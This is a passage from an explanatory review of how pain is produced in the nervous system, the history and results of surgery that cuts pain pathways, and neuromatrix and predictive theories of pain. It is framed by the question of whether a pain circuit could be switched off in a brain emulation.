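# Distributed pain processing and the search for a pain circuit that could be switched off in a brain emulation

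## How an injury signal becomes pain, and what switching it off would mean

Pain in humans depends on many parts of the nervous system, from nerve endings in the skin to several regions of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Neuroscientists have recorded from these parts, stimulated them and examined people who have lost them, but have found no single circuit whose removal reliably abolishes pain. This matters to surgeons, who have long tried to relieve pain by interrupting its pathways. It also matters for the more speculative case of brain emulation, which would copy a brain into software. Some writers on the ethics of emulation have proposed finding the part of the copy that produces pain and turning it off. Whether that would work depends on how brains produce pain.

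A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's neurons and connections closely enough to behave as that brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because the model doesn't contain the memory. Similarly, a program that prints "ouch" at the right moments need not contain anything like a pain circuit, whereas an emulation would contain a counterpart of whatever makes the original person say it.

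Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. The largest complete connectome (a map of the neurons of a nervous system and the connections between them) is that of a male fruit fly. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), while a human brain has some 86 billion neurons. A connectome is also not a working model, because it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) makes this point in explaining why online videos of a fly connectome playing computer games do not show an uploaded fly. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) wired a worm's connectome to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The simulated fly's walking was highly realistic even though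 the connectome came from a worm, which shows that lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model works inside as the animal does.

### Nociception, pain and suffering

A cook takes hold of the handle of a pan that has just come out of the oven. The hand jerks back before the cook feels anything, and a moment later it hurts. That night the cook, three weeks into a new job, lies awake wondering whether the hand will be fit for work.

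The jerk requires only nociception, the nervous system's detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, nociception can raise blood pressure or trigger a withdrawal reflex without the person feeling pain. The hurt is pain, and the sleepless night is closer to suffering, which *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome May Challenge the Interruption* treats as severe distress over events that threaten a person's intactness. Turk and Wilson, whose work appears in the same review, proposed that even a fairly weak injury signal can cause great suffering if the person believes that it is a bad sign, will never end and is beyond their control.

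In 2020, after nearly two years of work by a 14-member task force, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its 1979 definition of pain. It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies damage to the body's tissues, whether real or only threatened, or resembles an experience that does. Instead of resemblance, the 1979 version referred to experiences "described in terms of such damage". Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) report in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that this phrase implied a need for speech, which infants and other animals lack. The task force also consulted the philosopher Peter Singer, who replied jointly with Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea. They objected that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how others can tell.

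In the notes to its new definition of pain, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) warns that "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons." People can have nociception without pain, and pain without damage that a doctor can demonstrate. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* gives fibromyalgia, chronic migraine and pain that outlasts the healing of an injury as examples of the latter. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that IASP links pain to tissue damage and then permits exceptions. They would rather link it to nociception. Whoever is right about the wording, blocking every signal from injured tissue might well not stop some kinds of pain.

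### From the hand to the cortex

The signal from the cook's burn begins in nociceptors, sensory neurons whose endings in the skin respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to do harm. It travels along two kinds of fibre. A-delta fibres are thinly coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds conduction, and carry signals at very roughly 5 to 30 metres a second. C fibres have no myelin and carry signals at about one metre a second. A burned hand therefore hurts twice, with a sharp "first pain" and, around a second later, a duller and more burning "second pain".

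Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the grey matter of the spinal cord. Circuits within the cord produce the withdrawal reflex without needing input from the brain. Other neurons in the dorsal horn send long fibres across to the opposite side of the cord and up to the brain, so a burn on the right hand is processed mostly in the left half of the brain. The main bundle of these fibres is the spinothalamic tract, which carries injury and temperature signals to the thalamus, a paired structure near the centre of the brain that passes most sensory signals on to the cortex. *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats* reports that the fibres give off side branches on the way up to the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord.

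In the textbook account, a final neuron carries the signal from the thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), a strip of cortex that holds a map of the body surface. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* contrasts this with more recent tracing work in primates. In the newer account, neurons in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn connect to a different part of the thalamus, and the signal goes from there to the insula, an area of cortex hidden in the deep fold at the side of the brain. These dorsal horn neurons supply about half of the human spinothalamic fibres.

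Another route bypasses the thalamus. Some dorsal horn neurons send their fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. This nucleus connects to the amygdala, a structure inside the temporal lobe that plays a large part in fear and other emotional reactions. Recordings from electrodes inside human brains suggest that the brain starts reacting emotionally to a burn at about the same time as it registers it. According to *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula*, the amygdala begins to respond at virtually the same moment as the posterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the hemisphere. Because the two routes separate in the spinal cord, a switch that blocked the thalamus would leave the parabrachial route open.

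The brain can also reduce the injury signals it receives. The periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain, can activate fibres that descend to the dorsal horn and release serotonin and noradrenaline there. According to *Psychotherapy in pain management*, these chemicals drive local neurons that release enkephalins (opioids made by the body) onto the incoming nociceptor fibres and the spinothalamic neurons. Present-day brain models mostly leave out such chemical modulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could have every connection in the right place and still reproduce pain incorrectly.

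These are the regions that come up most often in research on pain:

| Region | Where it lies | Part in pain, on the usual account |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Centre of the brain | Passes spinothalamic signals to the cortex |
| Primary somatosensory cortex (S1) | Strip across the top and side of the brain, at the front of the parietal lobe | Location and strength of the stimulus |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex (S2) | Parietal operculum, the flap of cortex that covers part of the insula | Sensory features of the stimulus |
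| Posterior insula | Rear of the insula, next to the inner operculum | Strength, location and kind of stimulus |
| Anterior insula | Front of the insula | Meeting point of sensory and emotional signals |
| Anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) | Inner surface of the frontal lobe; many authors include the mid-cingulate cortex | Unpleasantness, attention |
| Amygdala | Inside the temporal lobe | Emotional and bodily reactions |
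| Prefrontal cortex | Behind the forehead; its orbitofrontal part lies above the eyes | Evaluation and expectation |
| Parabrachial nucleus | Brainstem | Relay to the amygdala |
| Periaqueductal grey | Midbrain, the top of the brainstem | Control of signals in the spinal cord |

Researchers have traditionally sorted most of these regions into two systems, which *A Manifesto in Defense of Pain Complexity* describes. In this scheme, a lateral system (S1, S2, the insula and the outer thalamus) processes where a pain is and how strong it is, and a slower medial system (the ACC, prefrontal cortex, amygdala and inner thalamus) processes how bad it feels. But the amygdala and the posterior insula respond almost simultaneously, which fits poorly with the idea that the medial system is slower. A meta-analysis of 222 brain-scan experiments, which *Supraspinal Mechanisms Underlying Ocular Pain* reproduces,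 found that the thalamus, S2, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex responded most consistently to painful stimuli, while S1, the amygdala and other regions responded only under some conditions. Scientists often call the consistently responding regions the "pain matrix", though some dispute the name.

Dum, Levinthal and Strick traced how spinothalamic input is divided among cortical areas in monkeys. They infected neurons in the dorsal horn with a herpes virus that passes from one neuron to the next in the direction in which signals travel, and followed it through the thalamus to the cortex. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* summarises the method. About 40% of the projections went to the posterior insula, 30% to S2, 24% to the mid-cingulate cortex and under 5% to S1, the textbook destination (Mouraux and Iannetti, 2018, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human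 brain*). About 70% of the input therefore reached the posterior insula and S2, which adjoin each other in the operculo-insular cortex (the posterior insula together with the neighbouring inner operculum).

However, this result maps only the most direct connections, not how strongly each area responds or how much each contributes to pain. In *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2018) aimed laser pulses that selectively activate nociceptors at all four limbs of 202 people and 12 freely moving rats. They found that even the slow C-fibre signals behind second pain evoke responses in S1, laid out according to its body map. Yet Mouraux and Iannetti, reviewing single-cell recordings in animals, describe S1 neurons that respond to nociceptive input as strikingly sparse. (Iannetti co-wrote both papers.) A small direct projection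 may have large effects, or S1 may get much of its input by longer routes, but the tracing result cannot show which.

### Three tests for a pain circuit

What would have to be true for one of these regions, or some set of neurons within it, to be *the* pain circuit?

Removing a pain circuit should stop pain permanently. Evidence on this test of necessity comes from lesions caused by strokes, surgery or experiments. Activating the circuit should produce pain without any injury. Evidence on this test of sufficiency comes from stimulation, usually with electrodes. Removing the circuit should also affect little else in the person. Lesions can provide evidence on this test of selectivity too, if someone examines what else the patient has lost.

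Passing one test is not enough to identify a pain circuit. A general anaesthetic deep enough to abolish pain also abolishes all other experience, so the activity it suppresses may be necessary for pain without being selective for it. Activating the nociceptors in a hand is enough to cause pain in a healthy, waking person, but only because the rest of the nervous system responds, so it does not show that pain resides in the hand. Sufficiency does not imply necessity either. Even if stimulating the posterior insula causes pain, a burn might still hurt without that region because other regions could also produce the pain. Switching pain off requires a target that is both necessary for pain and selective for it, and a successful stimulation experiment mostly helps narrow the search.

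Recording brain activity is the most common method in humans and the least direct. It can show that a region is active during pain and that its activity rises and falls with the pain people report. Mouraux and Iannetti list pupil dilation, along with nociceptor firing and the size of a leg reflex, among the measures that can reliably track reported pain, yet preventing the pupil from dilating would not relieve pain. In *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed*, Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022) observe that most brain studies either locate responses to pain or find patterns that predict its intensity. Neither approach tests whether a given region is necessary or sufficient even for decoding pain from a scan, and whether the brain needs that region to produce pain is a separate question.

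Recording is more useful for finding out how selectively neurons respond to painful stimuli. Many of the neurons that respond to such stimuli in the cortical targets of the spinothalamic tract also respond clearly, but less strongly, to harmless touch, and are called wide dynamic range neurons. Silencing them would presumably take away more than pain. Other cells respond only to stronger stimuli and are better candidates for silencing, but responding selectively to painful stimuli doesn't prove that a cell is necessary for pain.

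Lesions come closest to the experiment that the makers of an emulation would want to run, but their effects are hard to interpret because a stroke damages whatever tissue depends on the affected blood supply. A stroke can also cause pain where it would be expected to reduce it. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* includes patients with chronic pain after strokes in the posterior insula and inner operculum, the areas where most of the spinothalamic input arrived in the monkeys. In software, researchers could make a virtual lesion by silencing exactly the neurons they chose, and could then restore them.

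Researchers who switched off a suspected pain circuit in an emulation would need some way to tell whether the pain had gone. Mouraux and Iannetti argue that other measures of pain can be validated only against what people report. But a lesion can impair the ability to report pain as easily as it can reduce the pain itself. If the emulation stopped complaining, it might no longer be in pain, or it might still be in pain but unable to report it.

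## Cutting the pathway to the brain, and why pain comes back

For more than a century, surgeons have tried to stop pain by cutting the pathway that carries injury signals to the brain, at every stage from the nerve roots to the thalamus. *The role of neurosurgery in the treatment of chronic pain* (Teddy, 2016) reports that neurosurgery for intractable pain consisted almost entirely of such cuts until the early 1980s, and that the evidence for even the most successful ones came from non-randomised case series. Many patients got relief at first. Whether the relief lasted matters more for the idea of switching pain off, but is harder to find out.

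### Nerve roots and the dorsal horn

Sensory fibres enter the spinal cord through the dorsal roots, bundles that each serve a strip of skin (a dermatome) and the tissue beneath it. In a rhizotomy, the surgeon cuts some of these roots or destroys them with heat or a chemical. The patient loses other feeling in the area along with the pain, so surgeons reserve the operation for small areas, usually about three dermatomes. Destroying the lowest roots can also leave the patient unable to empty the bladder. Raslan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, in *Congress of Neurological Surgeons Systematic Review and Evidence-Based Guideline on Neuroablative Procedures*, found seven reports of rhizotomy for cancer pain, all case series. The largest had 73 patients. The others had between 5 and 20, with follow-up ranging from six weeks to eight and a half years. This is too little evidence to say how many patients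 get relief or how long it lasts.

*Rethinking the causes of pain in herpes zoster and postherpetic neuralgia* reports that cutting the nerve roots or removing the ganglia (the clusters of sensory cell bodies beside the cord) usually ended post-herpetic neuralgia, the pain that can persist after shingles, at once. Surgeons still gave up the operation because patients risked later developing anaesthesia dolorosa, pain in an area that has lost all feeling. The immediate relief suggests that the original pain depended on impulses from the damaged nerve. The later pain presumably didn't depend on those impulses, since the surgeon had disconnected the nerve from the cord.

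A road accident can do something similar by tearing the nerve roots of the arm out of the spinal cord, an injury called brachial plexus avulsion. Up to 90% of people with this injury have deafferentation pain, which is caused by the loss of sensory input, according to Chalil, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal Root Entry Zone Lesioning for Brachial Plexus Avulsion Injuries*. The pain typically begins several days after the accident. *Usefulness of screening tools in the evaluation of long-term effectiveness* attributes it to an abnormal pain generator that forms in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn after the normal input is lost. An arm can therefore hurt badly after its nerve roots are torn from the cord, much as an amputated limb can.

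Surgeons can try to destroy the generator with a dorsal root entry zone (DREZ) lesion, using heat or a fine blade on the place where the root meets the cord and on the outer part of the dorsal horn. A patient with torn roots has little feeling left to lose, but the operation can cause weakness. In *Dorsal root entry zone lesion*, Ferraresi, Basso and colleagues (2020) report success in 74% of patients in their largest series of brachial plexus avulsions, though the benefit faded over time.

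Ferraresi and colleagues found the operation ineffective for pain from spinal cord injuries. *Comparative outcomes of microsurgical dorsal root entry zone lesioning (DREZotomy)* lists a 2005 series of 38 patients with conflicting results. Long-term pain relief exceeded 50% in 77% of those who had the standard operation and in 85% of those who had a more thorough version. Nearly all of these patients had injuries at the very bottom of the cord, where an accident may damage roots as well. Ferraresi and colleagues also had good results with torn lumbar roots, so the two reports may describe rather different injuries.

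If destroying neurons that have lost their input stops the pain, those neurons were probably helping to produce it. Pain relief after dorsal root entry zone (DREZ) lesions is therefore some of the best human evidence that cutting off input can create a new source of pain. It isn't conclusive, because a DREZ lesion also destroys cells that pass signals up the spinal cord, so the source might lie further along the pathway.

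### Cordotomy

Cordotomy cuts the front outer quarter of the spinal cord, the anterolateral quadrant, on the side opposite the pain, mainly to sever the spinothalamic tract. The neurologist William Spiller had seen a patient who felt no pain below two tuberculous masses in this part of the cord, and he persuaded the surgeon Edward Martin to try cutting there. They published the result in 1912.

Most surgeons now use CT scans to guide an electrode through the skin and into the spinal cord between the top two vertebrae of the neck. The patient stays awake so that the surgeon can test the electrode's position with a small current. Tasker, Organ and Smith (1974), in *Physiological Guidelines for the Localization of Lesions by Percutaneous Cordotomy*, found that current within the tract usually produced tingling with warmth or burning on the opposite side of the body, and occasionally cold and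 pain. After this test, the surgeon heats the electrode to destroy the fibres around it.

When the lesion worked fully, Tasker and colleagues could push a hat pin through the patient's skin, or squeeze the Achilles tendon as hard as possible, without causing pain. Patients also lose the sense of temperature and itch on that side. They keep ordinary touch because the dorsal columns, at the back of the cord, also carry it. But *Clinical and instrumental evaluation of sensory function*, which tested 16 patients before and after surgery, found that light stimulation no longer startled or tickled them or gave them erotic sensations, even though their sensitivity to light touch, measured with instruments, had not changed.

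Other fibres run through the same quadrant. Cutting it on both sides of the spinal cord in the neck can cause Ondine's curse, in which the patient breathes normally while awake but too little when asleep. *The human spinothalamic tract* (Allam, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to damage to fibres that descend from the brainstem and control breathing. The quadrant also contains the fibres that reach the parabrachial nucleus (Basbaum, 2022, *History of Spinal Cord “Pain” Pathways Including the Pathways Not Taken*), so a cordotomy interrupts much of the route to the amygdala as well as the one to the thalamus.

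The early results in cancer patients are very good. A British registry, *Percutaneous cervical cordotomy for cancer-related pain*, followed 159 patients, more than half of them with mesothelioma. On a scale from 0 to 10, their worst pain fell from an average of 9 to 3, and the typical patient halved their dose of strong opioids. A small randomised trial, *Minimally invasive cordotomy for refractory cancer pain*, compared the operation with continued palliative care. After one week, six of the seven patients who had cordotomy reported that their pain had dropped by more than a third, while none of the nine others did.

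The trial had no sham operation, and surgery for pain can have a considerable placebo effect, according to a grant description on Grantome for a planned sham-controlled trial. A placebo effect could account for some of the fall in pain scores, but it much less plausibly explains why a patient can't feel a hat pin on one side of the body.

Follow-up in the British registry was too short to show whether pain returns after a year. The median follow-up was 9 days, and the median patient lived for 1.3 months after the operation. Raslan and colleagues expect relief to last at least six months. *Open Anterolateral Cordotomy for Cancer Pain* (Mazzucchi, Galieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 cancer patients who had the older form of the operation, in which the surgeon opens the spine, and counted adequate relief in 88%. However, seven of its eleven sources described only one or two patients, and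 surgeons may be more likely to write up successes.

Mazzucchi and colleagues also cite earlier figures in which the share of patients with unsatisfactory relief rose from 13% at 1 to 3 months to 53% at 6 to 18 months. For this reason, surgeons tend not to offer the operation to people likely to live more than a year or two, so the patients who could show how long relief lasts rarely get it.

Older series did include such patients. Basbaum cites a report by Cowley and Hitchcock in which pain relief after cordotomy for non-malignant disease fell to 20% within a year. *Four-decade maintenance of analgesia with percutaneous cordotomy* (2012), however, describes one person without cancer who had over 35 years of complete pain relief. This case shows that pain doesn't always return, but not how often relief lasts.

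Time alone may not explain the difference between cancer patients and others. Pain without cancer often comes from damage to the nervous system itself, and if its source is above the cut, the operation would do little for it, even at first. A fair test of how long relief lasts would have to follow patients with the same kind of pain for years, and nobody seems to have done that with a control group.

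Some patients also develop new pain, often at the matching spot on the other side of the body. In *New pain following cordotomy* (2001), 33 of 45 cancer patients developed new pain after a one-sided operation, and in 28 of them it was centred on that matching spot. It was usually weaker than the original pain and easier to control. In *Cervical Cordotomy for Intractable Pain* (Berger, Artzi and colleagues, 2021), 5 of 15 patients had pain on the opposite side immediately after surgery, as did 9 of the 14 still alive a month later.

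Eight of those nine patients had tumours along the midline or on the other side that might explain the new pain. They may not have noticed a weaker pain while a much worse one was present. In the 2001 series, however, scans found disease that matched the new pain in only eight patients, so tumours probably don't account for all of it.

A different complication is post-cordotomy dysaesthesia, an unpleasant and often burning sensation in the part of the body where the operation was supposed to stop pain. It followed 10% of the operations in Tasker and colleagues' series and was seriously disabling after 3%. *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain* puts the rate of deafferentation pain at up to 20%, with onset about two years after cordotomy. Few of the cancer patients in recent series live long enough to develop it.

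### The midbrain and the thalamus

A cut in the spinal cord is too low to relieve pain in the face, neck or shoulder. Surgeons can instead destroy the spinothalamic fibres in the midbrain, an operation called midbrain tractotomy or mesencephalotomy. This is also meant to remove pain on the opposite side of the body, and patients are likely to lose temperature sense there too, because the signals for both travel together. The operation can also impair eye movements, and Raslan and colleagues put the risk of death at 0.5% when surgeons operate on both sides. They consider it an option for cancer pain, though the evidence is weak. *Efficacy of intracranial surgical treatments for chronic pain* gathered 75 studies of brain surgery for pain, but only one study of midbrain tractotomy met its criteria, and it had five patients. There is no reliable estimate of how many patients benefit or for how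 long.

Thalamotomy, which destroys part of the thalamus, has a larger literature, with 287 patients in the same review. Surgeons have mostly aimed at the inner, or medial, thalamus, because a lesion there tends to leave ordinary sensation intact. Results vary widely. Raslan and colleagues describe a series of 52 cancer patients who had the medial thalamus destroyed with focused radiation; 8 had excellent relief, 20 had satisfactory relief and 24 had no substantial relief. In another series, in which surgeons used a heated electrode, 87.5% of patients with medial lesions and 96% of those with lesions in the sensory thalamus got relief.

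It is hard to say what these lesions removed. *The intralaminar thalamus* notes that early surgeons named their targets inconsistently, often destroyed several structures at once and in many cases did not make clear which kind of pain the patient had. More recent operations target the central lateral nucleus, a small part of the medial thalamus. *Neuroablative central lateral thalamotomy for chronic neuropathic pain* describes the relief as long-lasting but acknowledges that the evidence comes from a few small groups of patients.

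Damage to the thalamus, like strokes in the posterior insula, can cause pain. Basbaum gives the example of Dejerine-Roussy syndrome, severe pain that follows damage to the part of the thalamus where the spinothalamic tract ends.

### How pain returns after the cut

The simplest explanation is that the surgeon missed some of the fibres, and there is direct evidence for this in some patients. In Tasker and colleagues' series, the lesion had not made the painful area fully insensitive in 80% of the cases in which pain persisted. Two of the patients Mazzucchi and colleagues reviewed had poor relief after a first operation and good relief after a second. Anatomy also varies, and in some people part of the tract doesn't cross to the other side of the cord.

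But incomplete cuts can't be the whole explanation. Most patients in the Cowley and Hitchcock series lost their relief, even though autopsies confirmed that the surgeons had cut the right place. Berger and colleagues found that a lesion has to reach a minimum size, but that lesions above that size brought no extra benefit.

Signals may also get round the cut. Some neurons deep in the grey matter of the cord respond to both sides of the body and send fibres up both sides. Chains of short neurons also pass signals up the cord in many small steps, crossing from side to side. For his doctoral thesis, Basbaum cut halfway through the spinal cords of rats on the left, and then halfway through on the right several segments lower down, so that no long fibre from the hind legs had an uninterrupted route to the brain. The rats could no longer move their limbs in response to a painful stimulus on a hind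 paw, but they still turned their heads to switch it off. Karplus and Kreidl had got the same result in cats early in the twentieth century. These experiments show that the short chains can carry enough information for an animal to react to an injury. It is less certain whether they cause pain to return in people after cordotomy.

A third possibility is that the cut removes inhibition. In the 1890s Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, whose earlier work had helped establish the idea of a crossed pain pathway, found that cutting half of an animal's spinal cord made the opposite side insensitive, and that a second half-cut lower down could restore sensitivity. The second cut should not have had this effect if the first had simply interrupted a pathway. Brown-Séquard concluded that cutting the cord changes the balance of excitation and inhibition within it, and rejected his own earlier account. Most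 neurologists ignored his conclusion. Derek Denny-Brown later got a similar result with the second cut above the first, and suggested that the second cut had removed inhibition from the brainstem.

Lost inhibition would help to explain why mirror pain can appear immediately after surgery, long before new connections could grow, but not why only some patients get it. In a study that Allam and colleagues discuss, Treister and colleagues measured temporal summation before the operation. Temporal summation is the tendency for a series of identical stimuli to hurt more and more, and researchers use it as a sign that pain-processing neurons have become over-responsive, or sensitised. It predicted which patients would develop mirror pain. This is a correlation, but because the measurement came before the cut, it suggests that some patients' nervous systems were already predisposed to the new pain.

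Neurons that have lost their input may also start to fire without it. This firing is the proposed source of pain after brachial plexus avulsion, and the results of DREZ lesions support that explanation. The same process further up the pathway could produce burning in the numb area after cordotomy. Pain from a damaged spinal cord doesn't seem to need a trigger. *Intractable pain of spinal cord origin* (1992) reported that 95% of 127 patients had steady pain, while fewer than half had pain set off by touch or another stimulus. Steady pain fits with spontaneous firing, though it could also come from continuing irritation near the injury.

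The explanation based on the thalamus is the least secure. Head and Holmes proposed in 1911 that damage to the sensory pathway releases pain by removing inhibition in the thalamus. *A New Version of the Thalamic Disinhibition Hypothesis of Central Pain* (Craig, 1998) suggested a more specific mechanism, in which cold signals normally suppress burning pain. Craig's model for this is the thermal grill, alternating warm and cool bars that feel painfully hot even though none of them is hot enough to hurt. Someone who has lost the cold signals might feel burning all the time. Cordotomy usually destroys the sense of temperature, so the idea could apply to cordotomy patients too. However, Craig presented it as a hypothesis and listed predictions for others to test.

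*Chronic pain* reports that brain scans of patients with one-sided pain showed unusually low blood flow in part of the thalamus on the opposite side, and that cordotomy brought it back to normal. These scans were taken during a period of relief, so they neither confirm nor refute Craig's idea. Testing it would require scans of the patients whose pain later came back.

### Whether the brain needs the input

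Basbaum concludes from the return of pain that activity in the anterolateral pathways may be sufficient for pain but is not necessary. This seems right in the long run, but not immediately after surgery. A patient who can't feel a hat pin the day after the fibres are cut evidently needed them to feel it the day before. The fibres often stop being necessary later, as the nervous system changes around the cut.

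Pain can return after a cut for two different reasons. In some patients, signals from the original injury reach the brain again by another route, and a second or more complete cut might stop them. In others, neurons above the cut that have lost their normal input produce a new pain. The first cut may well have caused this new pain, and more cutting below those neurons would not remove it.

In an emulation, a virtual lesion could disable every fibre of the spinothalamic tract, including those a surgeon might miss, while sparing the fibres that control breathing. Researchers could also silence the parallel routes if they could identify them. But the neurons above the cut would still lose their usual input, and the more faithfully the model reproduced how real neurons adapt to that loss, the greater the risk that it would develop deafferentation pain.

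## The neuromatrix and predictive accounts of pain

Spontaneous firing by neurons that have lost their input doesn't by itself explain why someone with a numb or missing arm feels a burning hand or a cramped fist. According to the neuromatrix theory, a largely inborn brain network generates the experience of having a body, including its pains. According to predictive accounts, pain is an estimate the brain makes by combining an expectation with the signals it receives. Both theories allow for pain without any signal from the body, so blocking those signals may not stop it.

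### Phantom limbs and the neuromatrix

The psychologist Ronald Melzack set out the neuromatrix theory in a series of papers that began in 1989. In 1965, he and Patrick Wall had proposed the gate control theory, which holds that circuits in the dorsal horn turn injury signals up or down before they reach the brain. In *From the gate to the neuromatrix*, Melzack (1999) recalls that this earlier theory made it impossible to explain pain by the state of the tissues alone. He then concluded from phantom limbs that the brain does more than adjust incoming signals.

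In *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix*, Melzack (1990) estimates that 95 to 100% of people who lose an arm or a leg continue to feel it. At first the phantom has a normal size and shape, and amputees may reach for things with a phantom hand or try to stand on a phantom foot. Over the years it may fade or shrink into the stump, but an injury to the stump decades later can bring the whole phantom back. About 70% of amputees have phantom pain in the first few weeks, and half still have it after seven years. IASP's *Rethinking the role of the brain in driving phantom pain* gives a higher estimate of four in five for people who have lost an arm.

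People can feel a phantom limb without an amputation or even nerve damage. When doctors numb the nerves of an arm for surgery, about 95% of patients feel a phantom arm, usually at the side or over the chest, regardless of where the real arm is. If patients look at the real arm, they suddenly feel the phantom in the same place.

Some people born without a limb also have phantom limbs. Melzack mentions a six-year-old girl, born without a leg, who felt an upper calf and two toes, and another child who felt a palm and a middle finger. Children imagining a normal limb would probably have described a complete one. If the feeling of a limb came only from signals the limb had once sent, these children should have felt nothing.

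The third group is people with a complete break in the spinal cord, who often still feel their legs and lower body. One man who was thrown from a motorcycle felt for up to 15 hours as if he were still sitting on it, and couldn't make his phantom legs lie down where his real ones were. People with such injuries report itching, warmth, orgasm and severe pain below the break. Melzack and the neurosurgeon John Loeser described several patients whose pain continued after surgeons cut through the cord. Their pain persisted even when doctors also blocked the sympathetic nerves on both sides of the spine, which might have carried signals around the cut.

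Melzack concluded that the same brain processes produce both a phantom limb and the ordinary feeling of a limb. Signals from the body can trigger or modify these processes, but all the qualities of bodily experience, including pain, can occur without those signals. The processes also mark the body as one's own. Some people with damage to the right parietal lobe deny that a hand belongs to them, even when someone pinches it hard enough to make them cry out.

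Melzack proposed that the neuromatrix is a network of loops, some between the thalamus and the cortex and others through the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. Genes lay down its first connections, and sensory experience reshapes them. The loops separate so that different parts of the network can work at the same time, and repeatedly rejoin so that each part affects the others. As impulses circulate, the connections of the whole network give them a characteristic pattern, which he called the neurosignature. Neuromodules, the parts of the network that specialise in major events such as injury, add their own patterns.

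The 1999 version has more inputs. They include signals from the skin and internal organs, vision and the other senses, thoughts and emotions, the brain's own inhibition, and the hormonal and immune systems that respond to stress. The output determines what the person feels and how they behave. Melzack also suggested that prolonged release of the stress hormone cortisol can damage muscle, bone and nerve tissue, making chronic pain more likely. If this hypothesis is right, some of what sustains chronic pain lies outside the brain's wiring.

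In the neuromatrix theory, phantom pain has more than one cause. Burning pain comes from an abnormal neurosignature, which the network produces when it loses its normal moderating input. Cramping pain comes from commands to move, which grow stronger because the missing limb cannot respond. Shooting pains may arise in a similar way, from commands to move the whole limb.

### What could count against the neuromatrix

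This theory is hard to falsify. Melzack places the network in selected areas across the whole brain but doesn't give a complete list of them. When surgeons removed the somatosensory cortex to treat phantom pain, the phantom and the pain eventually returned, which fits the theory because most of the network was still there. If the operation had worked, a defender could have replied that the somatosensory cortex was an important part of the network. The theory also doesn't specify what the neurosignature of burning would look like in a recording, so nobody could show its absence.

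Melzack proposed one test. If pain depends on impulses that circulate through loops, injecting a local anaesthetic into one part of a loop should interrupt them. In rats, injections into the lateral hypothalamus and into the cingulum, a bundle of fibres, strikingly reduced experimentally induced pain. But a theory in which pain depends on an ordinary pathway through those places would predict the same thing. The finding also raises a difficulty, because if numbing one part of the network can stop pain, cutting out a part should stop it too, at least for a while. Perhaps it does, and the rest of the network then adapts. To make this testable, the theory would have to specify how much of the network a person can lose and how fast the rest recovers.

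The evidence from phantom limbs is also weaker for pain than for the feeling of having a limb. Patients with a numbed arm show that the brain can produce the feeling of an arm without any input from it, but not that it can produce pain in that arm without input. Patients with severed spinal cords are better evidence, since they were in severe pain. Yet Melzack accepts that cells in the cord above the break become overactive, and these cells can still send signals to the brain. He argues that a jumble of impulses from damaged cells could hardly produce a cramp in one particular missing muscle, or the pain of a bunion the person had years before the amputation. This is a good argument that the brain gives phantom pain its form, but it doesn't show that the pain would continue if the overactive cells stopped firing.

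If the theory is right, cutting the input removes a restraint on the network and may cause new pain. There would also be no single place to cut, and Melzack calls it impossible to destroy the network that generates the pattern for pain. Software would allow the whole network to be deleted, but this would also remove the feeling of having a body, which the same network produces. The later term "pain matrix", adapted from Melzack's, refers to a network supposed to serve pain in particular. The neuromodule for injury would be a narrower target, but no one has located it.

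### Pain as an inference

The second theory has the advantage that it can be written as a formula. It starts from the fact that the brain has no direct access to the state of a hand, only to noisy nerve signals. *Does active inference provide a comprehensive theory of placebo analgesia?* (Milde, Brinskelle and Glombiewski, 2023) describes the brain's problem as working out whether these signals reflect damaged tissue or only noise. Earlier experience helps, because a twinge in a knee that has been painful for weeks is more likely to be a real problem than the same twinge in a healthy knee.

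Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia*, apply predictive coding, a general theory of perception, to pain. Higher levels of the nervous system send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower levels send back the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the signal that arrives. The brain then revises its estimate to reduce the error. The size of the revision depends on the precision of both the prediction and the signal. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. A confident expectation has a small variance and therefore a high precision.

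When both the expectation and the input have the familiar bell-shaped distribution, the best way to combine them is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × expectation + (1 − *w*) × input

*w* = (1 / variance of expectation) ÷ (1 / variance of expectation + 1 / variance of input)

Suppose a patient expects a pain of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a variance of 100, and the injury signal corresponds to 70, with a variance of 300. The expectation is three times as precise as the signal, so *w* is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70, which is 40. If the patient were less sure and the expectation also had a variance of 300, the two would count equally and the pain would be 50.

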